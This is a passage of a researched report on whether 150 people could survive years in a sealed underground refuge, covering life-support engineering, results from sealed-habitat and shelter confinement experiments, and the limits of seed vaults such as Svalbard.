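In a sealed refuge, removing carbon dioxide is more urgent than replacing oxygen. A person uses about 0.84 kg of oxygen a day and breathes out about 1 kg of carbon dioxide (O'Sullivan, Kohl and colleagues, 2026, *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*). If nobody cleaned the air, carbon dioxide would pass NASA's limit of 0.4% in about 16 hours and reach 4%, which is dangerous to life, in just over a week. Oxygen would take about eleven days to fall from 21% to 14%.

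Early spacecraft and the space shuttle carried lithium hydroxide, which absorbs carbon dioxide but works only once. Each kilogram of carbon dioxide uses up about 1.1 kg of it, so 150 people would need 600 tonnes for ten years. The International Space Station instead uses zeolite, a porous mineral that traps carbon dioxide and releases it when heated in a vacuum. The air has to pass through a drying bed first, because zeolite that has trapped water has less room for carbon dioxide. A proposed specification for the station's equipment allows one kilowatt for a crew of four, or about 38 kW for 150 people. Zeolite beads slowly crumble into dust that can block the beds, so the refuge would need spares. It would also need vacuum pumps and a one-way outlet for the carbon dioxide, which the station vents into space.

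A ten-year supply of oxygen would weigh 460 tonnes. It is easiest to store as water, which an electric current can split into oxygen and hydrogen. About 520 tonnes of water would be enough, and would fit in a cube eight metres across. The equipment to split it would draw roughly 33 kW. It would also produce nearly 60 tonnes of hydrogen, which is explosive and would have to leave through the outlet too.

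From 2010 until about 2017 the space station recovered some of the oxygen in carbon dioxide. Its Sabatier reactor combined the gas with hydrogen to make methane and water:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

The crew could then split the water again. But half of the hydrogen ended up in the methane, which the station vented, so the reactor could process only about half of the carbon dioxide. The reactor shut down after its catalyst became contaminated.

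O'Sullivan and colleagues put the cost of sending cargo to the station at $10,000 to $40,000 a pound, so recycling is worth considerable effort there. On Earth, people can fill a refuge's water tanks before sealing it. Wasting hundreds of tonnes of water is acceptable if it means fewer machines that might break.

### Water

Astronauts need at least 2.5 litres of drinking water a day, according to NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023). At that rate, the refuge would need about 1,400 tonnes. A table from the National Space Society allows nearly 30 litres a day for all uses, including showers, dishes and laundry, which would require 16,000 tonnes, enough to fill six Olympic swimming pools.

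The International Space Station already recovers about 98% of its water. If the refuge did as well, it would lose about 0.6 litres per person per day, or 320 tonnes in ten years. The occupants would replace most of this themselves, because the body makes almost half a litre of water a day from food.

A deep well or a spring like Cheyenne Mountain's would be simpler, as long as the catastrophe did not contaminate the groundwater. Either way, the refuge would depend on pumps and filters, so it would need a few weeks' water in tanks to give people time to fix a breakdown.

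### Food

A person eats about 0.62 kg of dry food a day, according to Lunarpedia's *Needs and Effluents*, a wiki page that credits the figure to NASA. This is close to the 220 kg of grain a year used earlier for the Swiss shelters. At 0.62 kg a day, ten years' food for 150 people would weigh 340 tonnes. NASA (2023) gives a planning figure of 2.36 kg a day for packaged space food, which would bring the total to about 1,300 tonnes, but more than half of that weight is water and packaging.

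If the 340 tonnes were all grain, they would fill about 450 cubic metres and cost around $85,000. Wheat and white rice can keep for decades if they are cool, dry and sealed from oxygen. Vitamins are harder to store. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a test in which space food lost vitamins A, C, B1 and B6 over three years. Even when fresh, the food may have had too little calcium, potassium and vitamins D and K. Occupants would therefore need replaceable supplements or a small garden.

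NASA's planning guide for space missions (2018) assumes that crews on missions of 10 to 20 months will eat mostly stored food and grow about 15% of their food on board as fresh vegetables.

Growing everything underground would take an enormous amount of electricity. A diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day supplies energy at a rate of about 120 watts. Suppose that lamps turn half of their electricity into light that plants can use, that the crop stores 5% of that light as chemical energy, and that people can eat half of each plant. The share of the electricity that ends up as food is then

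0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.25%

At an efficiency of 1% to 2%, each person would need 6 to 12 kW for lamps alone, and the whole refuge would need roughly 1 to 2 MW. Making food chemically, as Baum and colleagues suggest, would take only 1.2 kW per person at 10% efficiency, but someone would first have to show that people can live on such food for years.

Crops also take in carbon dioxide and give off oxygen, but the air stays in balance only if the occupants eat what they grow and break down the stalks, roots and sewage. If they eat stored food, they breathe out carbon that the crops did not take from the refuge's air.

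### Power

With stored food, the refuge might run on 100 kW. Cleaning the air and making oxygen would use about 70 kW, leaving 200 watts per person for everything else, including lights, cooking and pumps.

Diesel generators could not supply even this much power for ten years in a sealed refuge. At 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon, they would burn about 2,000 tonnes of fuel. Burning a kilogram of diesel takes about 3.4 kg of oxygen, so they would also consume some 6,800 tonnes of oxygen, 15 times as much as the occupants would breathe. If the refuge grew crops under lamps, it would need 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes of diesel, and at that rate the Greenbrier's full tanks would last less than 25 days.

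| What 150 people need for ten years | Per person per day | From stores | With recycling or another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.84 kg | 460 tonnes | 520 tonnes of water, split by electricity |
| Carbon dioxide removal | 1 kg | 600 tonnes of lithium hydroxide | reusable zeolite and about 38 kW |
| Water, including washing | about 30 kg | 16,000 tonnes | 320 tonnes, at 98% recovery |
| Dry food | 0.62 kg | 340 tonnes | crops under lamps, 1–2 MW |
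| Electricity with stored food | 16 kWh | 2,000 tonnes of diesel | a 100 kW reactor or geothermal plant |
| Electricity with crops | 160–320 kWh | 20,000–40,000 tonnes of diesel | a 1–2 MW reactor or geothermal plant |

A nuclear reactor needs no oxygen and very little fuel. NASA's planning guide cites a 1992 design for an 8.7-tonne, 100 kW reactor on a planetary lander. At the same weight per kilowatt, a reactor to power crop growing would weigh about 90 to 170 tonnes. These figures come from a paper study, and a refuge would also need people to operate and repair the reactor.

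A geothermal plant uses heat from deep rock and needs no fuel. But in most places, rock hot enough to generate electricity lies several kilometres down, so practical sites are mainly in volcanic regions. Minerals from the hot water can also clog the pipes.

Either source could break down, so the refuge would need a reserve. About five tonnes of lithium hydroxide and four tonnes of stored oxygen would keep the air breathable during a month-long repair.

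### Waste heat

As in the Cold War bunkers, heat would build up, because rock carries it away slowly. For a roughly spherical cavern, the steady flow of heat into the rock is

*Q* = 4π*kr*Δ*T*

where *k* is how well the rock conducts heat, *r* is the radius of the cavern and Δ*T* is how much warmer its walls are than the distant rock. The refuge's 15,000 cubic metres of air would fill a sphere with a radius of about 15 metres. In granite, for which *k* is about 3 watts per metre per degree, walls 20 °C warmer than the distant rock would lose only 11 kW. The flow would start higher, while the nearby rock was still cool, and would be about 16 kW after ten years. But 150 people give off about 20 kW of body heat, going by Lunarpedia's average of 137 watts each. The refuge would eventually overheat even if nobody switched on a light.

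The power plant adds much more heat to remove. A reactor typically turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so a refuge generating 100 kW has to get rid of around 300 kW of heat, and one generating 1 MW has to get rid of around 3 MW. A geothermal plant may convert only a tenth of its heat, leaving even more to remove.

How much rock, groundwater or ice it would take to absorb the heat depends mainly on whether the refuge grows its own food:

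| Way of removing the heat | Stored food (300 kW) | Crops under lamps (3 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, warmed by 20 °C over ten years | a cube 130 metres across | a cube 280 metres across |
| Groundwater, warmed by 10 °C | 7 litres a second | 72 litres a second |
| Melting ice | 80 tonnes a day | 780 tonnes a day |

The rock figures depend on pipes spreading the heat evenly through the whole cube, which would take a large network of boreholes. Running water is easier to use because it carries the heat away.

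Going deeper gives more protection but makes cooling harder. Turchin and Green cite an average temperature rise of 25 °C per kilometre of depth and estimate that rock below one kilometre may be at 40 °C or more. Rock that hot would warm the refuge instead of cooling it, so the occupants would need chillers to survive.

### Spare parts

The space station can replace broken equipment because it gets eight or nine deliveries a year. A sealed refuge would have only the parts it started with and whatever its workshop could make.

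The occupants of a sealed refuge would need to store more spare parts than they expect to use. Suppose the refuge depends on 100 different parts, each of which fails on average once every two years, or five times in a decade. If the occupants stored five spares of each, any particular part would have a 38% chance of running out over the decade, assuming failures happen independently. To be 99% sure that none of the 100 ran out, they would need 15 spares of each, or 1,500 in total.

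Using the same part in many machines would reduce the number of spares needed. If there were only ten kinds of part, each used in ten places, about 75 spares of each kind would give the same confidence, which halves the total to 750. But a manufacturing fault in one kind of part could then disable ten machines at once. Rubber seals and batteries also deteriorate in storage, so a large stock of them may not last ten years.

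The refuge would also need goods such as clothing, wipes, tools and packaging. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a figure of about 1.5 kg of these per astronaut per day. At that rate the refuge would use 820 tonnes, more than its oxygen and dry food combined. A laundry and less packaging would reduce this considerably, but medicines would still expire.

### What happened when people lived in sealed habitats

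Engineers measure sealed habitats by closure, the share of the air, water and food used inside that the habitat regenerates. The Soviet Union began work on them in Siberia. In BIOS-1, algae supplied oxygen for one person, and BIOS-3 later housed three people with algae and crops, according to *Use of Photobioreactors in Regenerative Life Support Systems for Human Space Exploration*. In one 90-day run, the BIOS-3 crew grew about 48% of their food by dry weight. The researchers mixed untreated urine straight into the liquid that fed the plants, according to *Development of Nitrogen Recycling Strategies for Bioregenerative Life Support Systems in Space*.

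In a smaller test in the 1990s, NASA showed that a wheat crop could supply one person's oxygen and remove their carbon dioxide for 15 days, according to *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization*. NASA then planned a larger habitat called BIO-Plex but cancelled it in 2004.

#### Biosphere 2

The largest experiment was Biosphere 2, a glass building in Arizona that covered 12,700 square metres and included a small rainforest, a desert and an ocean. Eight people lived inside from 1991 to 1993. They aimed to grow all their food, recycle all their water and waste, and lose less than 10% of the air a year through leaks, according to Allen and Nelson (1999).

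The Biosphere 2 crew's 2,000 square metres of crops provided about 80% of their nutrition (Silverstone and Nelson 1996, *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2*). The rest came from seed stock and crops the project had grown and stored before the doors closed (Biosphere Foundation 2014, *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993*). Even with these stores, food was short. Walford and MacCallum (2002), both crew members, report that people ate 1,750 to 2,100 kilocalories a day for most of the two years and lost an average of 17% of their weight. The shortage also caused quarrels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Shortage Fed Tension in Biosphere 2*.

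Oxygen in the air fell from 20.9% to 14.2% in 16 months, which the designers had not expected, and the managers had to add more, according to *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar*. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned some of that gas back into oxygen, but the building's concrete absorbed it and trapped the oxygen in calcium carbonate.

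A new underground refuge could also lose oxygen if it combined soil with bare concrete. The concrete would absorb carbon dioxide and keep its level low, so the occupants might not notice that oxygen was falling. Sealing the concrete or growing crops in water instead of soil should reduce the risk.

Biosphere 2 also used an average of 700 kW of electricity, or almost 90 kW per person, according to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*. Its crops grew in sunlight, which an underground refuge would have to replace with lamps. But much of the building served ecological research, and a refuge could do without the ocean and the rainforest.

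#### Lunar Palace 1

The best results so far come from Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing, which has a floor area of only 160 square metres. Two groups of four volunteers took turns living there over 370 days in 2017 and 2018, according to *Microbiomes of air dust*, a study of the habitat's microbes. The longest single stay was 200 days. The crew grew 35 kinds of plants under lamps and fed some of the plant waste to mealworms, which they ate for protein.

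The researchers reported 98.2% closure by weight, including all of the oxygen and water. Water made up most of that weight, so the figure overstates how well the habitat supplied food. Each person used 18.6 kg of water a day but well under a kilogram of dry food, and the habitat produced 73% of that food. A refuge with the same performance would still need about 90 tonnes of stored dry food to feed 150 people for ten years. Microbes also broke down only two-thirds of the solid waste.

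The lamps' reported brightness allows a rough check on the power needed to grow food. If the lamps turned half of their electricity into useful light, they used about 5 kW per person, and about 1.5% of that energy ended up in food, which is in the middle of the 1% to 2% range.

The experiment also showed how quickly a small habitat can become unbalanced. The second group used about 12% more energy than the first and breathed out more carbon dioxide. Once carbon dioxide passed 3,000 parts per million, or 0.3%, the plants grew more slowly and absorbed less of it, so the level rose further. The researchers brought it down by adjusting the hours of light and how fast waste fermented. When they cut the power for up to four hours, carbon dioxide rose by about 250 to 310 parts per million an hour and returned to normal within a day. If the power had stayed off, carbon dioxide would have reached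 4%, a dangerous level, in about six days.

#### How close anyone has come to full closure

| Habitat | People | Length of test | Food grown inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3 (Soviet Union) | 3 | 90 days | 48% |
| CEEF (Japan) | 2 | 28 days | 92–95% |
| CELSS (China) | 4 | 180 days | 55% |
| Lunar Palace 1 (China) | 4 at a time | 370 days | 73% |
| Biosphere 2 (United States) | 8 | two years | about 80% |

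The percentages are by dry weight, except for Biosphere 2's, which is a share of nutritional needs. The Japanese test had the highest percentage, but it had more than twice as much planting area per person as Lunar Palace 1 and lasted only four weeks. In the Chinese CELSS test, the crew's diet fell from about 2,600 kilocalories a day to 2,000, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement*.

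No country has yet shown a completely closed system, according to Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues (2025) in *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems*. They consider waste recycling the hardest remaining problem, and cite estimates that a habitat would have to run for four to eight years before engineers could treat the technology as ready. They are arguing for more American funding, so they have a reason to stress what is missing, but the short tests in the table support their point.

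### Why submarines come home

Nuclear submarines already have power, cooling, oxygen and fresh water, so food usually limits how long they can patrol. Turchin and Green report that the newest British submarine could supposedly stay submerged for 25 years if it didn't have to collect food every three months.

An Ohio-class submarine could carry an estimated five years of supplies in place of its missiles. The 24 missiles weigh 1,416 tonnes, and 155 people each using 5 kg of food, medicine, clothing and spare parts a day would take 1,827 days to use that weight.

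Turchin and Green think a submarine could likewise go only about five years without an overhaul in port, because seawater corrodes the hull and barnacles grow on it. They suggest keeping the submarine almost still to reduce wear, and carrying spare parts and a metal 3D printer. They also worry that the chemicals for removing carbon dioxide would run out. This may be less of a problem than they think, because many nuclear submarines use a liquid that absorbs the gas, releases it when heated, and can then be reused.

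### From two years to thirty

Jebari's refuge would have to last about 15 times as long as the two-year Biosphere 2 experiment, with almost 19 times as many people. The space station has been occupied for much longer than two years, but only with regular deliveries and new crews.

Food is probably the easiest part of that gap to close. Thirty years of dry food for 150 people would weigh about 1,000 tonnes and fit in a cube 11 metres across. Storing food instead of growing it would avoid the megawatts of lighting and most of the cooling that crops require. After 30 years, some of the food would be near the end of its storage life, so the occupants would need to be able to grow more once they could go outside.

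The machinery is a bigger uncertainty. None of the five habitats in the table had to generate its own power without outside help, and their crews could have left in an emergency. Nobody knows which parts would fail in the tenth or twentieth year. Continuous occupation would help with this as well as with disease, because residents would discover many of the faults while factories were still making spare parts.

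## How do people cope with long confinement?

Most volunteers get through long confinement, though they often sleep poorly, get bored and have bad relationships with a few of the others. Nobody has tried sealing in 150 men, women and children for years with no set end date.

### The American shelter tests

Princeton University ran the first American confinement experiment in 1959. A couple and their three children spent 14 days in a soundproof basement room measuring 8 by 9 feet, according to Atomic Skies (2014), a history blog. Much larger tests followed. *State of the Art*, a civil-defence review by Carr and Garrett (1976), counts 82 tests with 7,106 people. Of these, 54 lasted one or two days, and none lasted more than 14.

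The American Institute for Research's *Psychological and Social Adjustment in a Simulated Shelter* (1960) describes four groups of 30 people, some of them children. Three groups stayed for a week and one for two weeks. Each person had about 8 square feet of floor and 58 cubic feet of air, roughly three-quarters of the floor space and two-thirds of the air in a Swiss shelter. The desire to leave grew a little each day, and mild depression was common around the middle of the stay, but neither became overwhelming.

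According to Carr and Garrett, nobody quit the early tests over intolerable discomfort, but the organisers had screened out about 75% of volunteers on psychological or physical grounds. The screening must have varied, because the American Institute for Research rejected only about 1% for psychiatric reasons.

The University of Georgia then ran harsher tests, using only the supplies that the government was putting into public shelters. In Hammes (1964), in *Shelter Occupancy Studies at the University of Georgia*, people slept on concrete covered with thin fibreboard, without blankets or water for washing. In the two-week tests they ate about 800 calories a day. This time some people did leave, as figures from Hammes and Ahearn (1966), in *Shelter Occupancy Studies at the University of Georgia*, show:

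| Test | People | Length | Temperature | Square feet each | Left early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1962 | 30 | 4 days | comfortable | 8 | 8 (27%) |
| Three tests, 1963–1964 | 90 in all | two weeks | comfortable | 8 | 15 (17%) |
| Summer 1964 | 300 | weekend | comfortable | 10 | none |
| June 1965 | 307 | one week | warm | 10 | 62 (20%) |
| September 1965 | 321 | weekend | warm | 10 | 8 (2%) |
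| Spring 1966 | 160 | weekend | warm | 6–7 | 22 (14%) |
| July 1966 | 504 | weekend | warm | about 7 | about 8 (2%) |

The reasons people left are hard to separate because the researchers changed several conditions between tests, including how much bedding people could bring. Heat alone doesn't explain why 62 people left in June 1965, because few left the warm weekend test that September. Crowding alone doesn't explain why 22 left in spring 1966, since the July group had about as little space. The clearest pattern is that a week in the heat was much harder than a weekend.

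Heat seems to limit what people will put up with. The American Institute for Research's observers thought that another two or three degrees Fahrenheit would have made people ask to leave. A cooling failure in an underground refuge could therefore damage morale well before it endangered anyone's life.

In Hammes's 1964 two-week test, eight of the 30 people left because of physical ailments or because they could not adjust. Hammes concluded that two weeks of confinement had no harmful psychological or social effects, but this conclusion depends heavily on the people who stayed.

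According to the website Atomic Theater, the last Georgia test, in August 1967, had 1,000 volunteers, and newspapers reported that very few left early. This was probably the test of 1,046 people that Carr and Garrett list as lasting one day.

### When a leader breaks down

One of the American Institute for Research's groups had no appointed leader. An unemployed 35-year-old youth director took charge, but the others found his decisions arbitrary and began to ignore him. He hardly slept for the first three nights. After a simulated radio broadcast described radiation sickness, he announced that he had it, and he started keeping a large screwdriver in his bunk. Someone pushed two notes under the door begging the researchers to remove him for the children's safety.

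On the sixth day the researchers persuaded him to come out, and he seemed to recover within hours. The group then did much better with another member in charge. In a sealed refuge, nobody outside could have removed him. The occupants would have needed a way to replace him, a room where he could stay safely, and someone able to treat him.

A group that already agrees on who is in charge has an easier start. In May 1963 the US Navy invited about 35 reserve officers to tour a shelter in Maryland and then asked them to stay, without saying for how long. Ross and Williams (1965), in *U. S. Navy Fallout and Blast Shelter*, report that the officers chose leaders by rank and organised themselves within two hours. Their only management problem in four and a half days inside was minor disagreement with the officers running the control centre outside.

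The conditions were favourable. The officers shared the same training, had a shelter built for 100 people largely to themselves, and could withdraw whenever they liked. They also knew their tour of duty lasted two weeks, which limited their uncertainty.

### Stays of months or years

The longest of the simulated space missions is Mars-500, in which six men lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days from June 2010. Each had about 92 cubic metres of space, more than 50 times as much as people had in the American Institute for Research's shelter. For *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) recorded the men's sleep with wrist monitors and gave them weekly questionnaires about mood and conflict.

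All six crew members finished, but only two showed neither distress nor disturbed sleep. One man developed worsening insomnia, averaged six and a half hours of sleep, and made 64% of the crew's lapses on an attention test. Another reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, though they were usually too mild to count as depression. These two men reported 85% of the conflicts.

Of the other two, one drifted onto a 25-hour day, and the other split his sleep between the night and daytime naps. For a fifth of the mission, at least one of them was the only person awake or the only person asleep.

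The man with depressive symptoms may simply have been the most candid. Before the mission, he scored lowest on a test of how flatteringly people describe themselves. Basner and colleagues warn that some of the others may have hidden their problems.

Shorter stays seem easier. A 105-day trial in the same facility found no change in stress levels or sleep patterns, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. But in an earlier Moscow experiment, SFINCSS-99, one of the 12 participants left on day 63, probably after a conflict at a New Year's party. Basner and colleagues note that its three crews had not met or trained together beforehand.

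All six crew members completed a year-long mission in 2015 and 2016 at HI-SEAS, a simulated Mars base on a Hawaiian volcano. A later four-person mission there ended within days in 2018 after one person had an electric shock and another withdrew. In July 2024, four people completed 378 days in a simulated Mars base in Houston as part of NASA's CHAPEA programme. NASA scheduled a second CHAPEA mission to end on 31 October 2026, so it is too early for full results.

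The eight crew members of Biosphere 2 split into two groups of four that barely spoke, partly because they disagreed about the project's managers. They still farmed and maintained the building together, and all eight completed the two years.

Antarctic winter crews are in some ways a better comparison, because most of them cannot easily leave for months. The anthropologist Lawrence Palinkas and his colleagues studied several hundred people who had wintered at American stations and estimated that about 5% developed a psychiatric disorder. Most of the others coped, although sleeplessness, irritability and low mood were common.

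### Which problems keep coming back?

Disturbed sleep is the best supported of the usual findings, since it appears in both Antarctic crews and the Mars-500 crew. The Mars-500 crew slept more on average as the mission went on, but several members slept badly or at odd hours. Lamps that follow a daily cycle might help people in an underground refuge keep the same hours.

Monotony is also common. The men in Mars-500 rated their workload at 43 out of 100 in the first quarter of the mission and about 30 in the third, and they became less active. A refuge that relied on stored food and reliable machines would be safer in many ways, but its occupants would have less to do.

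Subgroups often form, but they aren't always hostile to each other. After the mission, each of the Mars-500 men named the two crewmates he had talked to most. Nobody named the man who slept in split periods, and only one person named the man with insomnia. Some men were on the margins of the group, but the crew did not split into rival camps as the Biosphere 2 crew did.

Confined groups in very different settings have clashed with outsiders. The Mars-500 crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. The naval officers in Maryland and the crew of Biosphere 2 also quarrelled with the people running their projects. Part of the reason may be that it is easier to complain about people you don't live with. After a global catastrophe, a refuge might have no controllers to blame, and its occupants could direct some of that anger at one another.

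The evidence that morale dips in the third quarter of a confinement is much weaker. In 1991 the psychologists Robert Bechtel and Amy Berning proposed that morale falls just after the halfway point, when people realise they have as long again to wait. Some later studies of polar and space crews have found this dip and others have not.

Basner and colleagues found no third-quarter effect in the Mars-500 crew. The average depression score was 1.5 out of 100 in the first quarter, 1.4 in the second, 3.1 in the third and 2.8 in the last. One man accounted for most of the rise. Tiredness peaked in the second quarter, and conflicts with mission control peaked around the simulated Mars landing, halfway through. In any case, people who don't know how long they will be inside can't know when they have reached the third quarter.

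### How a refuge would differ

People who disliked a shelter test could go home. If 17% of the 150 residents of Jebari's refuge wanted to leave within two weeks, as in the Georgia tests, that would be about 25 people. In a pandemic, one of them could infect all the others by going out and coming back.

People would have a much stronger reason to stay in a shelter during a real catastrophe than during a test. The 62 people who left the hot shelter in 1965 were going home to a shower and a proper meal, and many might have stayed if there had been fallout outside. Carr and Garrett also note that people usually help one another in natural disasters. Fewer people may therefore break down in an emergency than leave a test.

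Grief would make things worse, and no experiment can reproduce it. The volunteers knew that their friends and relatives were safe, whereas people in a refuge might have lost almost everyone they knew. They would also have to live with having been saved when others were not.

There is little evidence on how children cope. Georgia's tests included a nine-month-old baby for a weekend, two-year-olds for a week, and a group made up almost entirely of children aged 7 to 12, also for a week. The two-week tests included children as young as seven. We can't learn from these tests what it would be like to raise a child underground for ten years, or to be a teenager there with only a handful of people the same age.

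### What might help?

The most obvious remedy is to select people who are likely to cope well. The American Institute for Research found that people who were well adjusted before entering a shelter usually coped better inside it. In Mars-500, stable differences between the men accounted for 55% of the variation in their answers about mood, stress and fatigue.

It is difficult to predict who will cope well with long confinement. Three space agencies chose the Mars-500 crew, and four of the six members still had problems. Many of these problems appeared early, so a trial stay of a few months might reveal more than an interview. Jebari's plan to draft residents at random would give up most of the benefits of selection, although it might seem fairer and would keep the refuge from filling up with one kind of person.

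Rotation would give residents a known end date and let people who were struggling leave, but only until the catastrophe began. After that, someone who had agreed to a year might have to stay for ten. In a shelter experiment that Carr and Garrett describe, people took more initiative when conditions matched what they had expected. Residents should therefore know from the start that they might have to stay longer than a year, and should practise for this.

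A trained leader may help reduce conflict. The American Institute for Research saw little open conflict in any of its groups, and the least in a group with a trained, appointed leader. However, it tested only one group under each set of conditions and compared the results to a series of case studies. Georgia's researchers found that untrained groups could organise themselves with a handbook, at least for two weeks. To handle disputes that lasted years, a refuge would need more than a handbook, including rules for sharing food, punishing theft and removing a leader.

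More space should help with privacy, but the Mars-500 crew had plenty of space and still slept badly. Useful work should reduce boredom, and a small garden would provide some, along with fresh vegetables. Crews often say they enjoy growing plants, though a comparison of similar crews with and without gardens would be stronger evidence. Growing most of one's food can be exhausting, as it was for the hungry crew of Biosphere 2.

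### Who decides when to open the door?

Every afternoon, the naval officers in Maryland measured a radioactive source that the organisers had placed outside to imitate fallout. They could estimate from the decline in the readings when it would be safe to go out. Everyone could check the readings, so the decision to leave did not depend on trusting one person's judgement.

A pandemic has no equivalent meter. The occupants would have to weigh two risks. Let *p* be the chance that the outside is still deadly, and *c* the chance that something fatal goes wrong inside during another month. If a month's wait would settle whether it is safe, they should stay as long as

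*p* > *c*

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the outside is deadly and a 1% chance of a fatal breakdown in the refuge over the next month. The occupants should then wait, even though the outside is probably safe. It will be hard to persuade people who have family nearby.

The refuge could reduce the risk by sending out one or two volunteers with a radio. If they stayed healthy for longer than the disease takes to appear, the others could follow. An airlock that allowed re-entry only after quarantine would also let anyone desperate to leave do so without endangering everyone else.

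It also matters how many people it takes to unlock the main door. If any of 150 people could open it alone, and each independently had a 1% chance of becoming desperate enough to do so in a given month, there would be a 78% chance that someone would open it that month. Jebari's majority vote would almost eliminate that risk. The vote would be much less protective if everybody received the same bad news at once, because a majority of 76 might then change their minds together. Requiring a second vote a week later would at least give them time to think.

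### How likely is a social breakdown?

The crews of Mars-500, CHAPEA's first mission, the year-long HI-SEAS mission and Biosphere 2 all stayed confined for at least a year without collapsing. Four successes are encouraging but do not rule out a high failure rate. If each crew had an even chance of succeeding, all four would succeed one time in 16, and with a three in four chance each, they would all succeed nearly a third of the time.

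Small crews are also more likely to have no serious psychiatric problems. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of developing a disorder, as in the Antarctic estimate, and that cases are independent. A crew of four then has an 81% chance of getting through the winter without a case. A group of 150 would average seven or eight cases and have about a one in 2,000 chance of having none. Screening could lower the 5% rate, but grief and an unknown end date could easily raise it.

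Larger groups also have advantages. Someone who falls out with a neighbour has other people to talk to, and the group can include a psychiatrist and replace a leader who breaks down. Submarine crews of about 150 adults can live together for three months, although they have naval discipline and a date for returning home.

The evidence does not show that social breakdown in a refuge is likely. But some occupants would almost certainly become ill or very hard to live with, and nobody has tested whether a refuge-sized group could look after them for years without outside help.

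## Would seed banks and knowledge vaults help survivors rebuild?

Existing vaults would probably give survivors little direct help, because they hold small samples or coded data in hard-to-reach places. A refuge could do better by storing a few tonnes of ordinary seed and some practical books, and by including people who already know how to farm.

### How a seed bank works

A seed contains a living embryo, which deteriorates and eventually dies. Drying and cooling slow this down. Seed banks, also called gene banks, typically dry seeds until water makes up about 5% of their weight, seal them in airtight packets, and store them at about −18 °C, the temperature of a home freezer.

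Seed bank staff test a few seeds from each sample every five to ten years to see how many still sprout. When the share that sprouts falls below about 85% of its original level, international standards advise planting some of the remaining seeds and harvesting fresh ones to freeze. Without people to do this, a vault will eventually lose its collection.

How long seeds survive depends on the crop and the storage. According to growers' tables, onion and parsnip seed lasts about one year in a cool, dry cupboard; maize two; carrots, beans and peas three; tomatoes and cabbages four; and cucumbers five. Very dry seed can last far longer. Botanists in Vienna sealed dried barley and oats in glass in 1877, and most of the grains tested about 110 years later still sprouted, without having been frozen. An American survey of some 42,000 gene-bank samples from 276 species found that seeds from the carrot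 and cabbage families aged fastest, and those from the spinach and cotton families slowest.

The Crop Trust's *Frequently asked questions about the Svalbard Global Seed Vault* claims that frozen seeds stay viable for decades, centuries or sometimes thousands of years. Gene banks have existed for less than a century, so nobody has measured the longer lifetimes under these conditions. Such estimates usually come from equations fitted to seeds that researchers aged quickly in warm conditions. One widely used version relates storage life *L* to temperature *T* in degrees Celsius:

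log₁₀ *L* = *K* − 0.0329*T* − 0.000478*T*²

Here *K* depends on the crop and how dry its seeds are. By this equation, seeds last about a nineteenth as long at 20 °C as at −18 °C. At −3.5 °C they last about half as long as at −18 °C, so frozen ground would be a good backup if a freezer failed.

### The Svalbard Global Seed Vault

Norway's government used this advantage when it built the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 on an Arctic archipelago. According to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *The Facility*, the seeds are more than 100 metres inside a mountain, where the permafrost stays at −3 to −4 °C. Refrigeration cools the store to −18 °C. The three halls, each about 9.5 by 27 metres, could together hold 4.5 million samples, but only one is in use.

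The vault cost about €8.3 million to build and about €20 million to upgrade later, and it costs about €1 million a year to run, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* by NordGen, the Nordic countries' gene bank, which operates it. The original construction cost less than half of what Larry Hall says he spent on his Kansas silo for 75 people.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault held 1,401,285 samples on 17 June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). In October, 21 gene banks added more than 16,000, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026). That brings the total to about 1.417 million, if nobody withdrew any in between. At that total, running costs come to about 70 cents per sample per year.

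Seed banks are missing some important crops. Coffee, cocoa, coconut and mango seeds die if they are dried and frozen. Bananas and potatoes rarely or never produce seeds, so gene banks need other ways to preserve them. This matters for survivors because potatoes provide a lot of food from a small plot.

#### A backup for other gene banks

The Svalbard vault is mainly meant to protect gene banks from ordinary losses. There are more than 850 gene banks worldwide, and a single broken freezer can endanger decades of work, according to the Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. Each gene bank keeps a working collection and sends duplicates to Svalbard. Only the institution that deposited a box may withdraw or open it.

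War is one of the risks to seed banks. Ukraine's October deposit in the Global Seed Vault contained 773 samples from ten crops. The country has also moved 51,000 samples to its western regions, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*.

The first withdrawal from the Svalbard seed vault came in 2015, during the Syrian civil war. ICARDA, an international research centre for farming in dry regions, had lost normal access to its gene bank near Aleppo. It withdrew about 38,000 samples, judging by figures from NordGen (2017). ICARDA grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco to rebuild its collection, and in 2017 it began sending fresh duplicates back to Svalbard.

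ICARDA's experience is good evidence that the backup works when one gene bank fails. But ICARDA still had trained staff, money, farmland in two peaceful countries and aircraft to carry the boxes, and survivors of a global catastrophe might have none of these.

#### When the tunnel leaked

The Norwegian government's *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is blasted into the rock base* says the vault is "designed for virtually infinite lifetime". In late 2016, within nine years of the vault's opening, an unexpected thaw let water into the entrance tunnel, according to Reuters. The Crop Trust's *Press Statement on the Seed Vault* (2017) says the ground around the tunnel had not refrozen as the planners expected. The water reached only the outer part of the tunnel and harmed no seeds, but pumps had to run around the clock.

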